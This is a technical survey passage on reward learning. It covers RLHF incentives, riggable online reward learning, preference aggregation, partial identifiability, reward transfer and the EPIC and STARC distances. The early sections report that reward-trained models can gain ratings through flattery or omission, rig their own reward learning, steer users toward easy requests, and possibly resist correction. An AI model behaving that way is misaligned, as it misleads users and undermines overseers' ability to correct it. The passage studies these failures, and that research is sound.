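The other four rules also lead to unwanted influence or excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF for language models to the third rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a good rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

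Planning less far ahead does not reliably help. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. If the same numbers described piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, rather than conspiracy theories, many parents would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues note that adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world does not solve this, because someone still has to decide which state of mind should count. Doing nothing about it is also a choice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained on preferences keeps optimising for those recorded when the data was collected, even as its users change.

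Carroll and colleagues keep reward functions but use a separate one for each state of mind, so their work extends the theory and also shows where it needs an ethical judgement from outside the theory.

An agent that learns its reward while already acting on it can have an incentive to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child who wants to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor can earn 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who maximises expected reward asks the mother. Even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 whatever the career, the child would still prefer the resulting 9 to the 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of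 learning riggable, because the learner can push the result towards a reward that is easier to earn.

They also trained agents on a small grid, with money to collect for bankers and a stethoscope for doctors. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither of them and went straight for the money, because it weighted the two careers equally until it asked. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

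The proposed fix is to tie the reward to something the agent cannot affect, such as what the mother would say if the agent asked her. An agent trained this way went for the stethoscope. But engineers would have to define "mother" and "asking" precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because fresh human feedback is also the main way to catch answers that a reward model overrates. An agent that maximises only its current reward model has no reason to steer later versions of that model towards easy rewards, but it might have a reason to resist correction.

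### One reward for many people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 20, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user. But users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

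Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Here is how the rule works if 60 people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while 40 people prefer Y to Z and Z to X:

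| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts Y first, although most people prefer X to Y. If the engineers had left Z out of the dataset, X would have come first. The 60 people who like X can also make it win by falsely saying that they prefer Z to Y. Y's average then falls to 40%, Z's rises to 50%, and X wins with 60%.

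There may be good reasons to use a Borda count, but developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model have usually not considered them. They also cannot simply switch to average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison does not show how much each person cares. Recovery is possible if disagreement affects every answer in the same way. Using average benefit could also let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

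As a partial remedy, they train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range when people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring answers by the low end of each range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. Using the low end is still a way of weighing people against one another, but developers choose it knowingly.

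### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using human preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. A ranking of options leaves those reasons out. Two people might both prefer a short answer, one because it is clear and the other because it hides bad news. A system that has only the ranking cannot predict what either would want in a new situation.

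Some values may also be impossible to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without seeing them as equally good. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 on one side should decide the choice, but it probably would not. A reward function can only rank one option above the other or rank them equally.

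Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe the data. A rater who judges how well an answer follows instructions is applying a standard for good assistants, not reporting what would make the rater's own life go best. So they propose aiming for such standards directly, with each AI system meeting norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated.

This changes less in practice than it seems to, because someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and when a grader turns that judgement into a number for training, that number is a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards for limited jobs such as buying groceries, planning a trip or helping with mathematics homework, where people will usually trade one consideration off against another.

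They mainly object to using one reward for a general assistant that helps the same person with many parts of life. Even if the reward adapts to each request, a system that adds up rewards across requests has an incentive to steer the person towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest building systems that have preferences about how to do each task but none about which task they get. Such a homework helper would try to explain fractions well when asked, but would have no preference between a question about fractions and a harder one. In 2024 they said it was still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

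## Does it matter that data cannot single out one reward function?

Even if people have a target reward and their choices follow the assumed behavioural model exactly, many reward functions may fit unlimited data equally well. The target reward is then only partially identifiable. How much harm this does depends on how engineers intend to use the learned reward.

### Matching the data to the use

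Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a precise test. They treat a data source as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns the data that people with this reward would produce. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the data cannot distinguish the two reward functions, which therefore belong to the same class. A use of the reward is another function, $g$, which returns whatever the engineers want to compute, such as a best policy. It also sorts reward functions into classes, because some differences between them have no effect on the result. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

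$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

If all the reward functions that would produce the same data are also equivalent for the intended use, it makes no difference which of them a learning algorithm picks.

In the robot vacuum example, the same data can pass this test for one use and fail it for another. A perfect planner turns right whether the large room is worth 6, 10 or 1,000, so all these values belong to one class. An engineer who wants a second robot for the same house can use any of them, because each makes turning right the best policy. But suppose the second robot will work in a house with a longer passage, where it reaches the large room one step later. The room's discounted value is then 4.86 if it is worth 6, and 8.1 if it is worth 10. The small room is still worth 5, so the robot should turn left in the first case and right in the second, and no number of demonstrations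 in the first house can determine which case applies.

### Changes that the data cannot detect

Skalse and colleagues describe each class by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. The best-known is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for every step to

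$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Take a trajectory of two steps with rewards 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Give the state in the middle a potential of 10 and the states at either end a potential of 0:

| | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Added by shaping | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | −9 | 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 |

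The potential adds 9 to the agent's reward when it enters the middle state and subtracts 10 one step later. After discounting, that 10 is worth 9, so the return stays the same even though the individual rewards differ. In general, shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, so it never changes how policies rank against each other.

An engineer can also make an undetectable change to the reward for an action with random consequences, by raising it for one possible next state and lowering it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this $S'$-redistribution. It includes any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen, since such a step does not affect the average.

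The following table gives their main results, all of which assume unlimited data and a known environment.

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution | Yes |
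| Maximum causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Any change to impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change to impossible steps and, in some environments, much more | Not always |

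"Noisy" here means that people make mistakes at the rates given by the logistic curve. These mistakes reveal more than perfect choices do, because their frequency depends on the reward. If the person steering the robot vacuum is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=0.25$ and the small room is worth 5, they turn right 73% of the time when the large room is worth 10, but only 52% of the time when it is worth 6. An observer who knows $\beta$ and the value of the small room can therefore calculate the value of the large room from the percentage. A person who turned the wrong way on a tenth of all runs, regardless of the rooms' values, would reveal no more than a perfect planner.

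Noiseless comparisons can be insufficient because they show which clip is better but not by how much, and an agent needs both to choose between gambles. Skalse later proved that noiseless comparisons determine the reward almost completely if people compare every conceivable trajectory, including impossible ones, and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Long trajectories make this possible because people can compare, for example, a small reward now with a larger one several steps later.

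Comparisons of short clips reveal more than comparisons of whole trajectories, because a clip can end before later steps cancel the reward that shaping added. In the two-step example, the first step is worth 0 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped one. If people compared a clip of this step with an empty clip, they would prefer the step half the time under the original reward and almost always under the shaped one. Experiments don't use empty clips, though, and if all the clips have the same length, comparisons cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every step. This constant does no harm if the task never ends, but an agent that can finish early may prolong the task to collect it. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such limits on clip length to later work.

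### The same environment

This ambiguity mostly does not matter if the trained policy will be used in the environment that the data came from. Every data source in the table except noiseless comparisons is then guaranteed to be enough to find an optimal policy.

Skalse has also proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy. Noisy behaviour and noisy comparisons leave no other ambiguity, so they determine the whole ranking. Optimal behaviour doesn't determine it, since, for example, a planner who always turns right never shows whether turning left would be better or worse than staying in the hallway. Skalse considers the ambiguity not very problematic for practical purposes.

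That judgement assumes that the behavioural model is exactly correct, and a wrong model can do much more damage. But it does answer the simplest version of the worry. Having infinitely many reward functions that fit the data is no more a problem in itself than having both a Celsius and a Fahrenheit value for the same temperature.

### A different environment

People often want to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. For example, engineers train robots in simulators that differ slightly from the real world. If a policy only had to work in the demonstrator's environment, it could often just copy the demonstrator. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another.

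Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities where the demonstrator acts, and $\tau_2$ those where the trained agent will act. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. By the theorem, some reward function $R_2$ differs from the true one only by $S'$-redistribution under $\tau_1$, and also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]=L(s,a)\quad\text{wherever }\tau_1(s,a)\neq\tau_2(s,a)$$

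This reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but in the new environment its average reward for each action whose consequences have changed can take any value.

For example, an agent can choose between an action $a$, which leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and a safe action, which always earns a reward of 0.1. Nothing happens afterwards.

| | Reward in $s_1$ | Reward in $s_2$ | Average for $a$ at 50% and 50% | Average for $a$ at 40% and 60% |
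|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Learned reward | −101 | 101 | 0 | 20.2 |

In the original environment, both reward functions make $a$ worth 0.1 less than the safe action. Under either one, a perfect planner always takes the safe action, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ takes it 52% of the time. If the chance of reaching $s_1$ then falls to 40%, the learned reward assigns $a$ a value of 20.2, and an agent trained on it always takes $a$, even though the true value of $a$ is now −0.2.

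The usual test of a machine learning system would not reveal the problem, since both reward functions predict new demonstrations from the old environment equally well. This differs from ordinary distribution shift. A spam filter may fail on a kind of message it has never seen, but unlimited data would determine the right answer for the kinds it has seen. Here the observer may have seen the same state and action a million times, and both next states as well, and still be unable to tell which reward function is right.

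Comparing outcomes would immediately reveal the difference between the true and learned rewards. Someone who compares a trajectory ending in $s_1$ with one ending in $s_2$ prefers $s_1$ 88% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the learned one. The theorem covers rewards learned from behaviour, because behaviour depends on the average reward for an action, but it does not cover comparisons of trajectories, in which people judge what actually happened.

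A reward learned from comparisons can still fail if the agent enters an environment where it can do things that were impossible before, or if the discount factor changes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two-step trajectory has a return of 0.5 under the original reward but 4.5 under the shaped one. If the agent could instead earn 1 immediately, the shaped reward would lead it to choose the two-step trajectory, which is worse under the original reward.

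The theorem allows rewards of any size, and the example is extreme mostly because it uses a reward of 101. If all rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1, the most misleading reward function that still fits the behaviour gives −1 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. It makes $a$ look worth 0.2 in the new environment, so the agent still chooses wrongly, but it loses only 0.3. If the chance of $s_1$ had fallen to 49% instead of 40%, the same reward function would make $a$ look worth only 0.02, and the agent would correctly choose the safe action. When the size of rewards is limited, a small enough change in this environment does no harm.

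The theorem also needs rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, $S'$-redistribution is impossible. Potential shaping can still cause trouble, however, because the amount it adds to an action's reward is based on the old transition probabilities. Suppose an action reaches a state with potential 10 half the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the action's reward, then subtracts 10 when the agent leaves that state, which also averages 4.5 after discounting. If the action reaches the state only one time in ten in a new environment, the agent still gains 4.5 but loses only 0.9 on average, so the action looks 3.6 better than it is.

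### Watching people in more than one environment

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people change their decisions when a government changes its policy, so past behaviour may not predict the effects of a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites this critique as a reason to look for the specific rewards that people face, rather than any rewards that fit the data. Economists usually remove the ambiguity among rewards that fit by assuming a normalisation, whereas Cao and colleagues study what further data would remove it.

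They start from the maximum causal entropy model with rewards for states and actions. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state $s$:

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The policy alone therefore gives no information about $v$. A person may choose the same action because it is pleasant now or because it leads to something good later. We can only tell these motives apart by changing how much the future matters or where the actions lead.

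The two-step example shows how a second discount factor helps. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and people choose between the two-step route and an immediate reward of 1. The table gives the share who take the two-step route.

| Rewards on the route | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 48% | 38% |
| 9 and −9 | 48% | 97% |

The two reward functions produce the same behavior in patient people but different behavior in impatient people. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward function are enough to determine it up to a constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Two demonstrators are not enough if shaping the true reward with one potential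 in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the condition can be checked by calculating the rank of a matrix. The matrix depends only on the discount factors and transition probabilities, so engineers who know these can check a pair of environments before collecting any demonstrations.

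It may be hard to find two people with the same reward function and different patience, but a deadline can serve the same purpose with a single demonstrator. If only one step remains, someone on the two-step route gets the first reward and never reaches the second. When the alternative is an immediate reward of 1, 27% of people would take the route if its first step is worth 0, and nearly everyone would if it is worth 9. Cao and colleagues show that watching someone approach a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward does not change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

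### When two environments are different enough

These results assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly, which would take unlimited data. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how bad this can be.

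The example has two states, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions don't affect which state comes next, so the demonstrator chooses at random. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The pair passes the rank test. But the exact opposite of the true reward, under which the good state is penalised, fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly. A realistic number of demonstrations could not rule it out.

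Now put an agent in a third environment, where the good state lasts forever and an agent in the worthless state can choose whether to leave it. An agent trained on the reversed reward usually stays where it is. Its return, including the entropy bonus, is 4.81 below the best possible, which is about 16.2. (The transition rule as printed in the example has the two states the other way round. The figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

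Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. Each environment has its own set of undetectable changes to the reward, and they measure the angles between these sets. If some changes are nearly undetectable in both environments, an angle is close to zero and the second environment adds little information about the reward. From these angles they derive two guarantees, both assuming a limit on the size of rewards. First, a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments works in any other environment with the same states and actions. Second, a reward learned from one environment works in others that differ from it only slightly. The second guarantee is a reason to be less pessimistic about training in simulators, at least if the simulator is accurate and rewards do not depend on the next state.

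In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) go further and let the algorithm choose which environments people demonstrate in. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the weight or friction of an object is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

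They prove that, after the first phase, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, however many environments are available. A new environment may add a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some aspects of the reward may matter there but have no effect on behaviour in any training environment.

In one set of experiments, simulated demonstrators gave 100 demonstrations in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers then tested the results in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss, shown here multiplied by 100:

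| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some training environments much more unusual than others |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing environments actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Learn a reward, using the environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learn a reward in a single environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy the behaviour from a single environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

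A reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator. This undercuts one of the main arguments for learning a reward, which is that it should still work when copied actions no longer do. Learning the reward from several environments largely restored its advantage over copying when the environments were all about equally different. The choice of environments mattered more when some were much more unusual than others.

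In a test with 100 mazes, the algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are useful because a demonstrator in one wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than any other. A version that skipped the first phase and chose mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. The full two-phase algorithm caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. All these results come from small environments, with rewards that were weighted sums of known features and demonstrators who followed the assumed model exactly.

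Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer when no second set of demonstrations is available. For example, drivers might give demonstrations on a closed test track for a system that will drive on city streets. They fix the reward with a normalisation of the kind economists use, and ask how best to estimate the policy for the new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error in the reward carries into the plan. Solving both problems together removes the largest part of this effect, and also did better in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But the combined method only reduces errors from limited data. If the normalisation is wrong, both methods converge to the same wrong policy.

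### Opponents who react

A change of environment doesn't have to be physical. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider rangers who want to learn what poachers want so that they can plan better patrols. The poachers respond to the patrols, so every new patrol plan puts the poachers in a new environment.

Suppose the rangers guard a site half the time. One poacher gains 4 there when it is unguarded and loses 4 when it is guarded. Another gains or loses only 1. Both get 0 on average, and the rangers see the same behaviour from both. If the rangers guard the site three-quarters of the time instead, the averages fall to −2 for the first poacher and −0.5 for the second. If another site is worth −1, the first poacher will tend to move there and the second will tend to stay.

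Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, rangers who only watch the response to one fixed strategy cannot be confident of getting their loss below a certain level, whatever method they use and however many observations they make. The remedy is again to vary the conditions deliberately. An algorithm that chooses patrols partly for what they reveal can reduce the loss roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ encounters, so 100 times as many encounters reduce it to about a tenth. No algorithm can do much better than this. In practice, though, an informative patrol may leave animals unprotected.

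### Choosing for the worst reward that fits

When no further data are available, most algorithms pick one reward function from the feasible set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that this doesn't show how bad the outcome could be. They also find the test of Skalse and colleagues hard to apply, and too strict because it counts any difference between two reward functions as a failure, however little harm it would do.

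They propose to choose whatever does least badly under the worst reward function in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. Let $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When the use is planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret. The smallest loss that anyone can guarantee is

$$\mathcal{I}=\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathcal{L}(r,x)$$

Lazzati and Metelli call $\mathcal{I}$ the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If $\mathcal{I}$ is small, engineers can go ahead despite the ambiguity. If it is large, they need more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

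In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the safe action is known to earn 0.1. Demonstrations at even odds show only that the rewards in $s_1$ and $s_2$ are opposite, so at the new odds $a$ is worth somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Compared with choosing the better action, an agent that always takes $a$ could lose 0.3, and one that always takes the safe action could lose 0.1. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time gives the best guarantee, an average loss of at most 0.075. If the limit on rewards were 101 instead of 1, the best guarantee would be a loss of at most about 10.1. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on this limit, which the engineers have to supply themselves.

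Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who drives on a three-lane road and likes some of the objects on it more than others. The task is to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true figure was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, narrowed it to between −0.62 and 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which was guaranteed to be off by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been off by as much as 1.64.

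The range mainly shows how much is still uncertain. It includes zero, so the six pieces of evidence had not settled which way of driving Alice preferred. The algorithm only handles questions whose answer is a difference in value between two policies. Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious, because it gives a bizarre reward function as much weight as a plausible one. Weighting them differently would require a view about which reward functions are likely.

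### What would settle the question

Theorem 4.2 proves that a disastrous reward function exists among those that fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm would pick it. Neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would avoid −101 and 101 if smaller ones fitted equally well. However, the poor results from single environments in Villin and colleagues' experiments came from an ordinary algorithm, and nobody had picked the reward function to make it fail.

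To test this directly, researchers could collect demonstrations in one realistic environment and train many reward models on them, with different network designs and random starting points. They would keep the models that predict fresh demonstrations equally well, train a policy on each in an altered environment, and score the policies with a known reward. They should begin with simulated demonstrators that follow the assumed model exactly, to rule out a wrong model of human behaviour as the cause of any failure. If the policies scored about equally well, and nearly as well as a policy trained on the known reward, the ambiguity would matter little in practice. If the scores varied widely, engineers would have good reason not to rely on demonstrations from a single environment.

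The missing theorem would bound regret for neural-network reward models in terms of how much the environment changes and how large rewards can be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have such a result for environments small enough to list in a table. With a version for larger systems, an engineer could decide in advance whether a simulator is close enough to the real world, or whether people need to give demonstrations in another environment as well.

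## How should the error in a learned reward function be measured?

Guarantees about reward learning usually promise low regret if the error in the learned reward is small, so they depend on how that error is measured. The obvious measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the learned and true rewards for each option. Suppose the true rewards of two options are 0.01 and 0. By this measure, a learned reward function that gives them 100 and 0 has a much larger error (almost 100) than one that gives them 0 and 0.01 (about 0.014), even though only the first ranks the options correctly.

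Researchers often test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, and the learned reward ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. The agent will still go to A, so the test won't reveal the error. But if A is out of reach in the next environment, the agent will go to C, the user's last choice.

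### Differences that do not matter

A useful measure ignores exactly those differences that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged: potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and Abate note that if two reward functions rank policies identically for one probability distribution over starting states, they do so for every distribution.

Most of the numbers in a reward function are irrelevant. With 100 states and 3 actions, there are 100 × 3 × 100 = 30,000 conceivable steps, each with its own reward. Removing the effects of shaping and redistribution leaves only 200 independent numbers, the same as the number of independent choice probabilities in the economists' models.

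Having the same best policies is a weaker condition. Suppose the robot vacuum in the hallway can also switch off at once, so that its returns are 5 for going left, 9 for going right and 0 for switching off. A learned reward that gave left a return of −5 would still make right the best choice, but it would rank switching off above going left to clean the small room. A robot that had not finished learning might act on that mistake.

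### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues built the first distance of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by rewriting each reward function in a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions of it:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random. The other terms cancel whatever shaping adds to the first term. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward leaves the distance unchanged.

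The calculation does not use the transition probabilities, so it can detect differences that do not affect the best policy in a particular environment. In one small grid, two reward functions had the same best policy as long as the agent always moved where it intended. The distance between them was still 0.27, because they differ in a way that would matter on a slippery floor, where only one would justify a detour around a cliff.

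Gleave and colleagues also proved that the EPIC distance limits regret, even in untested environments. But the limit is loose. With 20 states, 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weight on every step, it can be as high as the distance multiplied by 128,000 times the typical size of the rewards.

In practice the distance did better than this suggests. The researchers learned rewards in a simulated maze, trained new policies on them, and repeated the training in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better, and training on the true reward gave −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 in the altered one.

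| Learned reward | EPIC distance, varied steps | EPIC distance, expert's steps only | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.06 | 0.10 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, reward depends on state | 0.40 | 0.52 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | 0.93 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | 0.00005 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

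The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An expert never goes there, so Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's steps. The distance is informative only if the chosen steps include those a trained policy will take.

Including unusual steps causes a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's transition probabilities.

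### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, wanted a distance that is small when, and only when, little can go wrong. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it is a family of distances that all follow the same steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, work out the value $V^\pi$ of each state under it, and replace each reward with
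$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s),$$
which is how much better the action is than following $\pi$.
2. Divide by the overall size of the result, for example the square root of the sum of squares, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

In the hallway, the fixed policy chooses left, right and off a third of the time each. Its average return is 4.67, so the first step gives 0.33 for left, 4.33 for right and −4.67 for off. Cleaning the large room gets 0 because it is the only action available in the passage. The overall size of these values is 6.38, and dividing by it gives 0.05 for left, 0.68 for right and −0.73 for off. The table compares this true reward with four learned ones.

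| Learned reward | Plain distance | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for left, 18 for right, nothing for the large room | 21.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Correct, except that the large room is worth 6 | 4 | 0.39 | 37% |
| Correct, except that the large room is worth 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Every reward has the opposite sign | 22.4 | 2 | 100% |

The first learned reward function gives the reward for the large room one step early and doubles all rewards. These changes are harmless, but its plain distance from the true reward is nearly as large as that of the reversed reward.

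Worst-case regret here is the most true return the robot could lose by switching to a policy with an equal or higher learned return, as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. The second row shows why this is stricter than checking only which policy has the highest learned return. With the large room at 6, that policy is still turning right. But always turning left has the same learned return as a mixed policy of turning right 93% of the time and switching off otherwise. The mixed policy has a true return of 8.33, and always turning left has a true return of 5, so a training step from the mixed policy to always turning left would lose 3.33 out of a possible 9.

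Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance $d$ limits this regret from both sides. If $R_1$ is the true reward, $R_2$ the learned one, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ the expected returns under each, then

$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\ \le\ \max_{J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)}\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}\ \le\ U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The positive constants $L$ and $U$ depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, but not on the two reward functions. In the table, regret is between 0.5 and 0.95 times the distance. Any other distance with both limits must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one, at least for this definition of regret. An engineer would still need to know $U$, because the guarantee is of little use if $U$ is very large.

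When regret is measured this way, EPIC bounds it neither from above nor from below. Some pairs of reward functions are a positive EPIC distance apart even though they rank all policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so its guarantee applies only to that environment.

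Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. Changing how EPIC measured size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.05.

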